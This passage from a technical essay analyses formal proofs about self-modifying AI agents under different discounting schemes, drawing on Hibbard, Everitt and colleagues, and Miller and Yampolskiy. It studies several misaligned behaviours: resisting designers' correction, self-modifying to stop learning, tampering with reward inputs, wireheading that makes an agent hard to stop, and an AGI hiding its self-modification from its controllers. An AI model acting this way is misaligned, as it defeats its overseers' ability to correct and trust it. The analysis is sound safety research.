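| Full method | 0.030 | 0.0035 | 0.0074 |

Ko and Huh describe the improvement in the hyperbolic task as several orders of magnitude. This is true of the investment decisions, where the error fell from 0.041 with the best competing method to less than 0.0000001, but for consumption the error fell by a factor of about 18.

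The method in the second row, like Schultheis and colleagues' approach, fits a network to the value equation. Its large error under survival weights suggests that a valid recursion does not guarantee an accurate solution. But Ko and Huh ran this baseline themselves, on a problem with five state variables, while Schultheis and colleagues' tasks had one or two.

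## Proving that an agent will not modify itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program could give itself new goals. The best-known argument that it would not is informal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

A self-modification affects everything the agent does afterwards, so a faster algorithm brings lasting benefits and a changed goal does lasting harm, judged by the agent's current goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If it lets someone give it the goal of burning books, it will destroy what it currently wants to keep. The agent has to decide before the change, using its present goals, and a later version will serve those goals best if it still has them.

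Omohundro doubts that designers could simply forbid self-modification. An agent that would gain from a change will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers give it an aversion to editing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the edited code. It is safer if the agent has no reason to want a harmful change, and the later proofs are meant to show that it has none.

The informal argument assumes that the agent can predict what a modification will do, that it judges the result by its present goals, and that a later self with the same goals will make the choices the present self wants. Under sliding hyperbolic discounting, the last assumption can be false even if the utility function never changes.

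### Hibbard's proof, line by line

A policy $\pi$ in Hibbard's model returns a pair $\langle a', \pi' \rangle$, the next action and the next policy. Two equations define the value of a policy:

$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\,v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi,ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao).$$

The first is the one-step recursion. The second averages over the next observation $o$, using the agent's beliefs $\rho$. The self-modifying agent $\pi^*$ chooses the best pair of action and successor:

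$$\pi^*(h) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a,\,\pi}\; v(\pi, ha).$$

Several pairs may tie for the highest value, so Hibbard adds a rule that if any of them has $\pi^*$ as its successor, the agent picks one that does. He reasons that self-modifying for no gain is not worth the effort. He takes the requirement of a strict gain from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is strictly better.

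Proposition 4 states that, after every history, $\pi^*$ chooses itself as its successor. Besides a constant $\gamma$ and the rule for ties, it assumes that the environment has no access to the agent's program. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history $h$ the agent takes action $a'$ and hands over to a different policy $\pi'$. By the rule for ties, this pair must be strictly better than every pair that keeps $\pi^*$. In particular, $v(\pi',ha') > v(\pi^*,ha')$.
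2. Both sides are averages over the next observation, with the same probabilities. The left side can be larger only if $\pi'$ is better after at least one observation $o$. Write $h'$ for the history $ha'o$. Then $v(\pi',h') > v(\pi^*,h')$.
3. After $h'$, let $\pi'$ choose the pair $\langle b,\sigma\rangle$ and let $\pi^*$ choose the pair $\langle c,\tau\rangle$. Expanding both sides with the recursion gives $u(h') + \gamma v(\sigma,h'b) > u(h') + \gamma v(\tau,h'c)$.
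4. Subtract $u(h')$ from both sides and divide by $\gamma$. This leaves $v(\sigma,h'b) > v(\tau,h'c)$.
5. But $\pi^*$ chooses the pair with the highest value after $h'$, and $\langle b,\sigma\rangle$ was one of its options. So $v(\tau,h'c)$ is at least as large as $v(\sigma,h'b)$, which contradicts step 4.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $u(h')$ is 0.5, and after $h'$ the policy $\pi'$ is worth 5 while $\pi^*$ is worth 4.1. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.9 gives 5 for the pair that $\pi'$ chooses and 4 for the pair that $\pi^*$ chooses. But $\pi^*$ could have chosen the pair worth 5, so these numbers are impossible.

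The proof uses the constant factor twice. In step 4, terms cancel because both sides contain the same utility and the same positive factor. In step 5, the constant factor ensures that today's agent and the later agent value choices in the same way. In steps 1 to 4, $v$ measures how today's agent values the choices made after $h'$, while in step 5 it measures how the later agent values them when it chooses. The contradiction follows only if these are the same function, which they are when the factor is constant and the utility function is unchanged. If the two agents rank the options differently, the later one can choose a pair that today's agent considers worse, and step 5 no longer contradicts step 4.

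Hibbard concludes that the agent will not modify its utility function or its discounting. Neither appears as a separate object the agent can edit, so such a change matters only through the policy it produces. Beliefs are different because an agent cannot use its current predictions to work out that other predictions would be more accurate. It has to learn this from past observations, and the model already includes that kind of learning.

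### Two kinds of self-modification

Everitt and colleagues (2016) use two models to examine the question more closely. In the first, policy modification, each action combines a world action, such as a chess move, with the name of the policy that the agent will use next. In the second, utility modification, the action includes the next utility function instead, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. In both models the agent can make any available modification at any step without penalty. An agent that does not modify itself selects its current policy or utility function again.

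The first model refers to policies by names, such as computer programs, because an action cannot select every possible policy. If it could, histories would record those selections, and there would be more rules from histories to actions than policies to select. Some policies therefore have no name, but Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

Self-modification in this sense includes more than editing code. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because it has changed its future policy. But an ordinary learning program does not modify itself when it gets better at a game. It still follows the same rule, which maps its whole history to an action, and only the history has changed.

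The two models are nearly equivalent. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for this function, so an agent that can choose any utility function can also change its policy in any way. The models differ only if the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.

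### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues' running example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its moves are legal and on who wins. Its initial utility function returns the latest reward. The agent then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace this utility function with one that always returns 1.

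Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates value. Let $u$ be its current utility function and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation. Let $u^+$ and $\pi^+$ be the utility function and policy that the action selects for the next step, and let $h'$ be the next history. The three definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u^+(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
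\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi^+}(h')\,]
\end{aligned}$$

As before, $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the Q-value of the action that $\pi$ chooses after $h$. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score the entire future with their current utility function $u$. The ignorant agent assumes that $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts the choices of the policy it has just selected.

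In the chess example, suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and good play earns an expected reward of 0.5 per step. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to play well, so suppose that it earns 0.1 per step. The agent makes a good move now and chooses whether to rewrite its utility function at the same time.

| Agent | Value of keeping $u$ | Value of rewriting $u$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | Rewrite |
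| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | Keep |

The first result is that rewriting is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation, because it can give itself a utility of 1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value any policy can have. Even if the agent correctly predicted how badly it would play after the change, it would still score that play as perfect. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its rewritten utility, and people might find it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper does not work out when each outcome would occur.

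According to the second result, the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid self-modification, and may turn itself into a bad player by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. Knowledge alone does not prevent the problem, because an agent can have an accurate model of self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula.

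The third result is that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. Its value function must predict what the modified agent will do, and must judge this by the current utility function. The second condition is not enough alone, because the ignorant agent also meets it and still risks modifying itself through indifference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result as if the second condition were enough, although the same summary mentions this risk.

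### The induction behind the third result

By definition, a realistic agent's first policy, $\pi_1$, maximises the expected utility that will actually result, as measured by the initial utility function $u_1$. Everitt and colleagues call its good performance "nearly tautological". But $\pi_1$ chooses only the first action directly. That action selects $\pi_2$, which chooses the second action and selects $\pi_3$, and so on. The theorem has to show that optimality survives every handover. Write $Q_1$ for the realistic value under $u_1$. The claim is that

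$$Q_1(h,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h,\pi_1(h))$$

for every date $t$ and every history $h$ that the agent can actually reach by that date. In words, whatever policy is in control by then, its next action is as good as the one that the original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction on the date. The claim is true on the first date because $\pi_1$ itself is in control. Now suppose that on date $t$ the policy in control, $\pi_t$, chooses an optimal action, which consists of a world action $a$ and a successor $\pi_{t+1}$. Suppose also that the successor would act suboptimally after some observation $e$.

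The agent could instead have chosen the same world action $a$ and handed over to $\pi_1$. The immediate utility and the probabilities of the observations would be the same, because neither depends on which policy the agent selects. The policy $\pi_1$ does at least as well as $\pi_{t+1}$ after every observation, and strictly better after $e$. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every observation a positive probability, so handing over to $\pi_1$ would have had a higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi_t$ chose an optimal action. The successor must therefore act optimally after every observation, and the same argument applies at the next time step.

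A small difference in value can decide whether the agent selects a successor. Suppose the successor would lose 2 units of value after an observation with probability 0.01 and would otherwise play perfectly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, selecting it lowers expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. An exact optimiser rejects it because of this loss alone. If the agent gave the observation probability 0, the loss would not count, and the agent could select the faulty successor.

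Like Hibbard's proof, this one uses a single value function, $Q_1$, to evaluate both the choice of successor on date $t$ and the successor's own choices on date $t+1$. The definition of $Q_1$ includes a constant $\gamma$.

### How the theorem strengthens Hibbard's

Hibbard's agent never modifies itself, partly because of its rule for ties. Without that rule, his proof shows only that no other policy is strictly better than $\pi^*$. The agent could still switch to a policy of equal value, and the proof does not establish how that policy would choose its successors. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement therefore establishes only that some optimal policy is non-modifying.

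They also note that the same statement holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every modification as a tie, so a rule that breaks ties in favour of the current policy would also stop it from modifying itself. Such a rule is defensible as a design choice, but the ignorant agent's safety then depends entirely on it, because the agent's value function gives it no reason to avoid even a disastrous modification.

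The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. Everitt and colleagues argue that this matters more for safety than Hibbard's result, which shows only that things can go right, not that they cannot go wrong. The agent may still modify itself, but each successor must choose actions as good as the original's on the histories that actually occur. It could, for example, switch to a faster program that chooses the same actions. Because such changes can be useful, Everitt and colleagues do not want the utility function to punish self-modification. A blanket penalty would discourage useful changes too, and a penalty that spares them would be hard to write.

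Everitt and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard assumes. They first ignore self-modification and take an optimal policy over world actions, whose existence follows from Lattimore and Hutter's work. They then turn it into a policy that takes the same world actions and always selects itself. Selecting other policies cannot do better, because a single policy that never modifies itself could produce the same world actions as any sequence of selected policies.

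### What the guarantee assumes

Besides constant discounting, the theorem depends on several assumptions.

*Beliefs and utilities do not depend on modifications.* If two histories differ only in the modifications the agent made, the agent must assign them the same utility and expect the same observations after the same world action. This excludes environments that can read the agent's program and respond to it. Hibbard's assumption about access to the program also excludes them.

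This assumption rules out exceptions that Omohundro had already described. An agent may want to change its stored utility function if its utility depends on what that function contains. It may also benefit from deleting parts of the function that it expects never to use, if storing them takes a lot of memory. In a third case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and shows this to its opponents to deter an attack.

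For example, suppose that an agent's future is worth 10 if nobody attacks the agent, 4 if someone attacks and the agent does not retaliate, and 3 if it does. If an attacker can see that the agent would never retaliate, it attacks, and the agent ends up with 4. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to value revenge, the attacker stays away and the agent gets 10. The modification is worthwhile by the agent's original utility function only because the attacker can see it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds cases that involve payment or threats. A poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all these cases the agent still judges changes by its current goals, but changing itself serves those goals.

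*The agent knows the consequences of its actions for itself.* The chess agent knows that the command would rewrite its utility function and how it would play afterwards. A rover that does not know that hitting a rock would damage its computer is not protected in this way. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, so that the agent could learn which actions modify it.

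The induction assumes that the agent optimises exactly. It rules out a successor that is worse by 0.018 only because the agent never accepts a loss, however small. Tětek and colleagues show that the guarantee fails for agents that make small optimisation errors.

*Only histories that the agent reaches matter.* A later policy may act terribly after a move that the agent never makes. If the chess agent always opens with its king's pawn, it could select a successor that would play absurdly after any other first move. This does no harm as long as the agent acts as planned, because those positions never arise.

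The guarantee also covers only changes to the agent itself. In the chess example, utility equals the reward that arrives through the interface. A realistic agent would keep this utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program so that it always reports wins. Everitt and colleagues point this out and treat tampering with the input as a separate problem. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot whose utility is the number of wins recorded in an internal register. This robot can increase the number directly, while a robot that values actual wins has no reason to.

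### Agents that resist correction

Because a realistic agent judges every change by its current utility function, it has the same reason to resist changes by other people as to avoid modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the main risk of such an agent. If the designers made a mistake in $u_1$, the agent will resist correction, because a corrected agent would get less $u_1$-utility. The formal model contains nobody else who can change the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, and the warning is an inference from the value function. But the inference is short, and Omohundro makes it too, with the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

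An agent may also modify itself to remove behavior that its designers built in. Some agents start with a provisional utility function and are supposed to revise it as they learn what people want. Depending on the design, a realistic agent may prefer to modify itself to stop learning, so that its later selves keep pursuing the provisional goal. Designers may also have an agent occasionally try actions that seem inferior, so that it does not get stuck with a wrong model of the world. These trials usually lower expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, so it may modify itself to stop making them.

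*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) connects this resistance to time consistency. If an agent's reward function can change, the agent may optimise a different objective at each step, and its preferred policy may change as a result. An agent that plans for these changes has a reason to preserve its present reward function. In the paper's example, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, because contact with the user could lead to a new reward function. An agent that ignores future changes of objective doesn't have this reason to avoid the user. But if it is also indifferent to what its later selves will do, as the ignorant agent is, it has no reason to avoid damaging itself either.

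## Redoing the self-modification argument without constant discounting

The proofs by Hibbard and Everitt and colleagues work because today's agent and the later agent judge the later choice the same way. A constant discount factor guarantees this, but so do many other discount functions. Neither paper covers those cases, so the arguments here adapt their proofs. The proofs hold almost unchanged under fixed-date discounting. They fail under sliding discounting with a varying factor, where an agent that predicts its own behaviour correctly can have a good reason to modify itself.

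### Rerunning the induction with fixed-date weights

Let $d_t$ be the weight on date $t$, whatever the evaluation date. Assume for now that every weight is positive and that their sum is finite. If we measure value in units of utility on the current date, the realistic value of an action $a$ on date $t$ is

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,u(h') + \frac{d_{t+1}}{d_t}\,V_{t+1}^{\pi^+}(h')\Big].$$

This is the 2016 definition with $d_{t+1}/d_t$ in place of $\gamma$, and $u$ is the agent's initial utility function.

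Now suppose that on date $t$ the agent chooses the best world action but hands over to a successor $\pi_{t+1}$ that would act badly after some observation. It could have taken the same world action and handed over to its original policy $\pi_1$. The immediate utility and the probabilities of the observations are the same either way, so the second option is better by

$$\frac{d_{t+1}}{d_t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,V_{t+1}^{\pi_1}(h') - V_{t+1}^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big].$$

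The difference inside the brackets is never negative, and it is positive after the observation that leads to bad behaviour. The agent gives that observation a positive probability, and the factor in front is positive, so an exact optimiser would not choose the bad successor. This holds for any positive factor, even if the factor is different on other dates.

Hibbard's proof adapts just as easily. In the step that cancels $\gamma$, both sides of the inequality concern the same history, and so the same date. Both therefore contain the factor $d_{t+1}/d_t$, which we can cancel instead. The later agent still chooses by the value function that today's agent uses, which gives the contradiction.

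The faulty successor described earlier would lose 2 units of value after an observation with probability 0.01. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the discount factor is 0.333 on date 1 and 0.818 on date 9. Selecting this successor would lower expected value by 0.0067 on date 1 and 0.0164 on date 9, so the agent rejects it both times. By date 1,000 the factor is 0.998, so the agent becomes far more patient as it ages. It has no reason to prevent this change, because its relative weights on any two dates stay the same.

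A shorter proof by Tětek and colleagues also works without constant discounting. Suppose that by date $t$ the agent's policy has become worse than the original by an average of $\delta$, in units of utility on that date. Valued from date 0, the loss is $(d_t/d_0)\,\delta$. Since the original policy was optimal, this loss must be 0, so if $d_t$ is positive, $\delta$ must also be 0.

Lattimore and Hutter showed that every time-consistent discount function is a fixed-date list, apart from differences in scale. The induction therefore covers every such function whose weights are positive and have a finite sum. It would still work with a positive factor that depends on the agent's situation and world action, as in Pitis's axioms, because the situation and action are the same for the two options being compared.

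### When later dates have no weight

Now suppose the agent has a fixed lifetime, with a weight of 1 on dates 0 to 4 and a weight of 0 from date 5 on. On date 4, the factor $d_5/d_4$ is 0, so the agent's values are unaffected by how badly its successor acts from date 5 on. The chess agent could replace its utility function while making its last move that counts, and this would be as good as any other choice.

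The equation in the 2016 theorem still holds, but trivially. If we leave values undivided, every policy is worth 0 from date 5 on, so any successor is as good as the original by the original standard, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. Hibbard's rule for ties would keep the old program in place, but by then that program assigns every action the same value.

This matters to anyone who has to deal with the agent after its lifetime, because an indifferent agent acts arbitrarily, while a successor with new goals may pursue them competently.

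A single zero in the middle of the list has less effect. If only date 3 has a weight of 0, the agent is indifferent to what happens on date 3, but it still rejects a successor that would lower utility on date 4. Strict protection ends only when the total remaining weight reaches 0.

A program could reach this point through rounding. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds $0.9^t$ to 0 from about date 7,070 on. An agent that discounts from date 0 could then no longer tell good successors from bad ones. Dividing by the current weight, as in the equation for $Q_t$, avoids the problem.

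### Whether rescaling utility is enough

Tětek and colleagues say in a footnote that the 2016 results do not depend on the time horizon or the discounting, "by simple utility scaling". They presumably mean that other discount weights can be built into the utility function. If we want the weights $d_t$ but the theorem requires $\gamma^t$, we can multiply the utility at time $t$ by $d_t/\gamma^t$. The discounted sum then gives each original utility the weight $d_t$.

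This works for a fixed lifetime because the multiplier becomes 0 when the lifetime ends. After that, the theorem holds only trivially.

For weights that fall slowly, the multiplier grows without limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights $1/(t(t+1))$, it is about 3.7 on date 100 and about 35,000 on date 200. Everitt and colleagues require utilities between 0 and 1. Tětek and colleagues allow utilities to grow with time if they stay below $\mu^t$ for some $\mu$ with $\gamma\mu < 1$. The multiplier eventually exceeds every such bound, so rescaling does not prove the result for power discounting, although the direct induction does.

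Sliding weights cause a more serious problem because each evaluation date needs a different set of multipliers. The day-0 and day-30 agents would then have different rescaled utility functions, but the theorem assumes that the agent evaluates the whole future with one utility function.

The footnote is therefore right about positive weights attached to fixed dates, though not always for the reason it gives. It is too broad if it is meant to cover all discounting. The same paper lists exponential discounting among its assumptions and describes it as the only time-invariant kind that leads to consistent preferences. The footnote may not have been meant to include inconsistent discounting, but its wording does not exclude it.

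### Where the contradiction disappears

With sliding weights, we have to say whose weights we are using. Write $v_k$ for value by the weights of the agent on date $k$. Suppose that this agent would rather hand over to another policy $\pi'$ than keep its own program. The first four steps of Hibbard's proof still work if we use $v_k$ throughout. They lead to a history $h'$ on the next date for which

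$$v_k(\sigma,h'b) > v_k(\tau,h'c).$$

Here $\pi'$ would choose action $b$ and successor $\sigma$, while the unmodified agent would choose action $c$ and successor $\tau$. But the unmodified agent makes its choice on date $k+1$ and uses the weights of that date. All we know about its choice is that

$$v_{k+1}(\tau,h'c) \ge v_{k+1}(\sigma,h'b).$$

Under constant discounting, $v_k$ is $\gamma$ times $v_{k+1}$ for these options, so the two inequalities contradict each other. With other sliding weights, both can be true.

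The choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31 is an example of this, with a gap of thirty days instead of one. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2 prefers to wait for the 110 under its day-0 weights, but to take the 100 under its day-30 weights. A day-0 agent can want a different day-30 agent without contradicting itself.

Hibbard's conclusion that the agent will not modify its discounting follows from his assumptions, but one of them is a constant discount factor. A constant factor gives geometric weights, which are the only sliding weights that today's agent would want its later selves to use in every environment. The proof therefore does not show whether an agent with other sliding weights would keep them.

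The 2016 theorem concerns policies, which never recalculate anything, and it assumes that the first policy is optimal by the day-0 weights after every history. Such a policy already waits for the 110, and the induction works with those weights tied to their dates, but the policy is precommitted from the start. An agent whose program restarts the weights every day follows a different policy, which takes the 100 and so does not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

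### An incentive to freeze today's weights

A sophisticated agent expects to take the 100 on day 30, so on day 0 it values its future at 14.29. If it can change itself so that it will wait, that value rises to 15.28. The agent would therefore give up a reward of almost 0.99 on day 0 to make the change.

The gain lasts only until the agent's preference switches on day 25. On day 24 the change is still worth 0.38 by that day's weights, but from day 26 on the agent wants the 100 and has no reason to interfere.

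The best successor for the day-0 agent judges every later choice by the day-0 weights, giving date $t$ the weight $1/(1+0.2t)$ whatever the current date. No other successor can have a higher day-0 value, because this one follows the best plan by the day-0 weights after every history. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, a successor whose weights on the remaining dates are not proportional to the day-0 weights would choose worse in some environment.

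A hyperbolic agent would not adopt an exponential curve instead, even though exponential discounting is consistent, because no exponential curve matches its day-0 weights. Those weights fall by a factor of 0.833 over the first step and 0.972 from day 30 to day 31, and no single $\gamma$ equals both. To see what the agent would lose by adopting one, suppose that on day 1 it can also choose between 90 immediately and 100 on day 2. By the day-0 weights, these are worth 75 and 71.43, so the day-0 agent wants its day-1 self to take the 90.

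| Discounting of later selves | Choice on day 1 | Choice on day 30 | Total day-0 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, sliding hyperbolic | 90 | 100 | 89.29 |
| Day-0 weights, frozen by date | 90 | 110 | 90.28 |
| Constant, γ = 0.89 | 90 | 100 | 89.29 |
| Constant, γ = 0.95 | 100 | 110 | 86.71 |

A constant discounter takes the 90 only if its factor is below 0.9, and waits for the 110 only if its factor is above 0.909. No constant discounter therefore makes both of the choices that the day-0 agent wants. Adopting a factor of 0.95 would be worse for the day-0 agent than doing nothing.

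Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, arrive at the same kind of modification for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's. Their agent starts with the weights $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the delay from the present. After the modification it uses $1/(1+t+m)$, where $m$ is the number of periods since the modification. Since $t+m$ is the delay measured from the date of the modification, the agent keeps its original weights but ties them to fixed dates.

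In their example, the agent can take 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these rewards are worth 8 and 10, but on Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so the unmodified agent takes the 16. If the agent modifies itself on Monday, then on Tuesday $m$ is 1 and the values are still 8 and 10, so it waits for the 30.

The changed agent has no reason to change back. If it restored the sliding weights on day 30, it would take the 100 and lose 6.94 by its frozen weights, measured in units of day-30 reward. The frozen weights are fixed-date weights, so the induction shows that the agent has no reason to change them. The general result still requires the weights to have a finite sum, and those of a plain hyperbola don't, even when frozen. In this example the values are finite anyway because the rewards end.

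Omohundro's argument for protecting one's goals favours rewriting the sliding formula here. The formula refers to "now", which is a different date every day, so an agent that leaves it alone will change its priorities between day 30 and day 31. The agent can keep its current priorities by rewriting the formula.

Two agents that start with the same discount formula can end up with permanently different priorities because one could modify itself earlier. If the agent first becomes able to modify itself on day 10, it freezes the day-10 weights and still waits for the 110. If it first gains this ability on day 28, the frozen weight for day 31 is 0.875 times the weight for day 30, so the agent takes the 100.

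Freezing can also remove protection an agent would otherwise have. On day 0, the agent with a constant horizon of five steps prefers 0.1 on date 4 to 1 on date 5, but by date 4 it would rather wait. Freezing the weights secures the 0.1 but also gives the agent a fixed lifetime, so it cares about nothing from date 5 on. The day-0 agent does not object, because all behaviour after date 4 is equally good by its weights.

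### When the agent leaves itself unchanged

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent cannot find it acceptable for its future self to choose against its current preferences. If it did, they say, its utility function would not really be its utility function. This argument shows that today's agent disagrees with the later choice. Whether it acts on that disagreement depends on what it expects to happen and the drawbacks of making a change.

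A naive agent assumes that its day-30 self will wait for the 110 as planned, so it values its future at 15.28 with or without the change. It therefore rejects the change if making it would lower that value at all. The ignorant agent also mispredicts its later behaviour, but the naive agent's error is about what it will do if it stays the same.

The agent must also expect a choice in which the two sets of weights disagree. If the day-30 reward is 90 instead of 100, the day-0 and day-30 agents both prefer to wait, and changing the weights gains nothing. If the original choice arises with probability 0.1, the expected gain falls to 0.099. The more conflicts an agent expects, the more reason it has to change itself.

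Borrowing can remove a conflict without changing the agent. Suppose the 100 and the 110 are sums of money and the agent can borrow at 1% a day. On day 30 it can choose the 110 and borrow about 108.9 against it, which is better than the 100 even for an impatient agent. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will value money by the standard geometric formula. This settles which payment to take, but the agent's selves can still disagree about when to spend it.

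An agent can also delay a modification forever if the loss from it comes before the benefit. As an illustration with numbers that are not from the papers, suppose a modification lowers the agent's utility by 6 on the day the agent makes it and raises it by 10 on some later day. The agent has quasi-hyperbolic weights with $b = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$, so today counts fully and every later day counts half.

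- Changing itself now is worth $-6 + 10/2 = -1$.
- Changing itself tomorrow is worth $-6/2 + 10/2 = 2$.
- Never changing itself is worth 0.

A naive agent plans to make the change tomorrow. The next day it faces the same numbers and postpones again, like the person in Miller and Yampolskiy's example who every day intends to clean their room the next day.

The benefit here has to be something the agent can recognise, such as a faster planning program. It could also be preventing the day-30 conflict, if the agent foresees that conflict but wrongly trusts itself to make the change tomorrow. A fully naive agent would not value preventing the conflict.

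A lower cost is not enough to stop the delay. If the modification costs $c$ today and $c'$ tomorrow, changing today is better than changing tomorrow only if $c < c'/2$. So with no deadline, the naive agent acts only if it expects the cost to more than double overnight.

When the cost is 6, a sophisticated agent would not make the change either. It knows that each later self will value acting at −1 and will decline. But it would like tomorrow's self to act, because it values that at 2 today. If it could easily bind tomorrow's self to act, it would. Whether an agent modifies itself can therefore depend on which modifications are easy to make, even when they all lead to the same result.

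### Why an AGI might keep inconsistent preferences

Miller and Yampolskiy do not regard inconsistent preferences as irrational, since an agent can rank its options completely and transitively on every date and still rank them differently from one date to the next. They also think such preferences are likely. If an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, they expect it to be inconsistent because most ways of discounting are. An AGI built from human preferences could also inherit their inconsistency.

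The first argument assumes that each discount weight depends on how far away a reward is from the present. If weights are instead attached to fixed dates, any list of weights gives time-consistent preferences. Counting the possible discount functions is also a poor way to judge how likely each kind is, because programmers often choose a constant factor for its simplicity.

Miller and Yampolskiy then give six reasons why an AGI might not modify an inconsistent utility function, at least at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its designers blocked such changes to keep its goals in line with human needs. In the model, this removes the frozen successor as an option, so a sophisticated agent has to settle for 14.29. But locking a sliding formula in place also locks in the daily change of priorities, which may not be what the designers wanted. To keep the agent's priorities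 stable, they would have to choose consistent weights before locking the formula.

The AGI may also not want to change itself. Its utility function could penalise self-modification, for example. The 2016 theorem excludes such penalties, but they are easy to add to the example, where a penalty above 0.99 would prevent the change. Miller and Yampolskiy give another version of this reason. Someone who wants a very charitable partner but dislikes being neglected for strangers might keep both feelings even if they could edit either. This is plausible for goals that conflict at a single time, but it is less convincing for discounting, because freezing today's weights does not require today's agent to give up any of its present goals.

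An agent might not need to change its utility function if it can bind its later selves in other ways. A person who expects to put off cleaning can promise to pay a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow. Similarly, an AGI could restrict its later self's options, or leave that self with less ability or information, so that following the earlier plan becomes the later self's best choice.

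In the model, any method that guarantees the 110 has the same benefit of 0.99, so the agent should choose the one that sacrifices the least value. Weakening the later self is likely to sacrifice a lot, because it harms other decisions too. Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge this danger, and add that the method fails if the later self could face too many situations for the earlier one to give instructions for each. Binding also leaves the disagreement in place, because the day-30 self still values the 100 at 8.33 more than waiting. It therefore has a reason to look for a way out, which an agent with frozen weights does not have.

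A fourth reason is that an AGI that people still control might delay the change to avoid revealing that it can depart from the purposes they gave it. The self-modification proofs exclude this case because they assume that nothing in the environment can observe a modification and respond to it. Without that assumption, delay can be worthwhile, but it has a drawback that Miller and Yampolskiy do not discuss. An agent that waits until day 26 will no longer want to secure the 110. The day-0 agent therefore cannot leave the change to a later self, because that self would freeze its own weights instead.

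The fifth reason is lost time. After a very rapid rise in intelligence, an AGI might be hurrying to reach distant resources before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. Spending even a few nanoseconds on modifying itself would then mean losing some of them permanently. In the model, this is an immediate loss, which the agent has to weigh against the value at stake in all its later conflicts. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the AGI might wait before fixing the problem. But if it is naive about its own delays and the loss stays the same, it may never fix it.

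The last reason comes from relativity. Frozen weights depend on how much time has passed, and elapsed time differs between observers moving at very different speeds or in very different gravitational fields. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. When the copy returns, it has experienced less time, so the two may disagree.

In the example with κ = 0.2, suppose 30 days have passed for the original since the weights were frozen, but only 10 for the copy. The original's discount factor for the next day is 0.972 and the copy's is 0.938. Offered 100 now or 105 tomorrow, the original waits and the copy takes the 100. Two agents with the same constant factor would make the same choice, however much time each had experienced.

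Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an AGI only partly bound to its past wishes might travel at high speed, or near a black hole, to change how much time passes for it. If the agent has fully adopted the frozen weights, its earlier self would approve of any such trip because both judge it by the same weights and the same clock, though the designers still have to choose that clock.

A clock fault would have the same effect as the copy's journey. If the agent with frozen weights loses its record of the date and restarts its count from 0, its factor for the next day falls from 0.972 to 0.833, and on day 30 it takes the 100 after all. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose one with time-consistent preferences. A constant factor meets this recommendation without a clock, but fixed-date weights do so only as long as the agent keeps track of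 the date.

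## Estimating how errors grow in self-modifying agents

The 2016 theorem by Everitt and colleagues protects only exact optimisers. An agent that makes small errors may select a slightly worse successor, which then chooses the next one, and so on. Tětek and colleagues calculate how much an agent can lose in this way. They keep the 2016 model of policy modification and consider four kinds of error:

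- An ε-optimiser makes choices whose value is within ε of the best.
- A misaligned agent has a utility function that is off by up to ε after any history.
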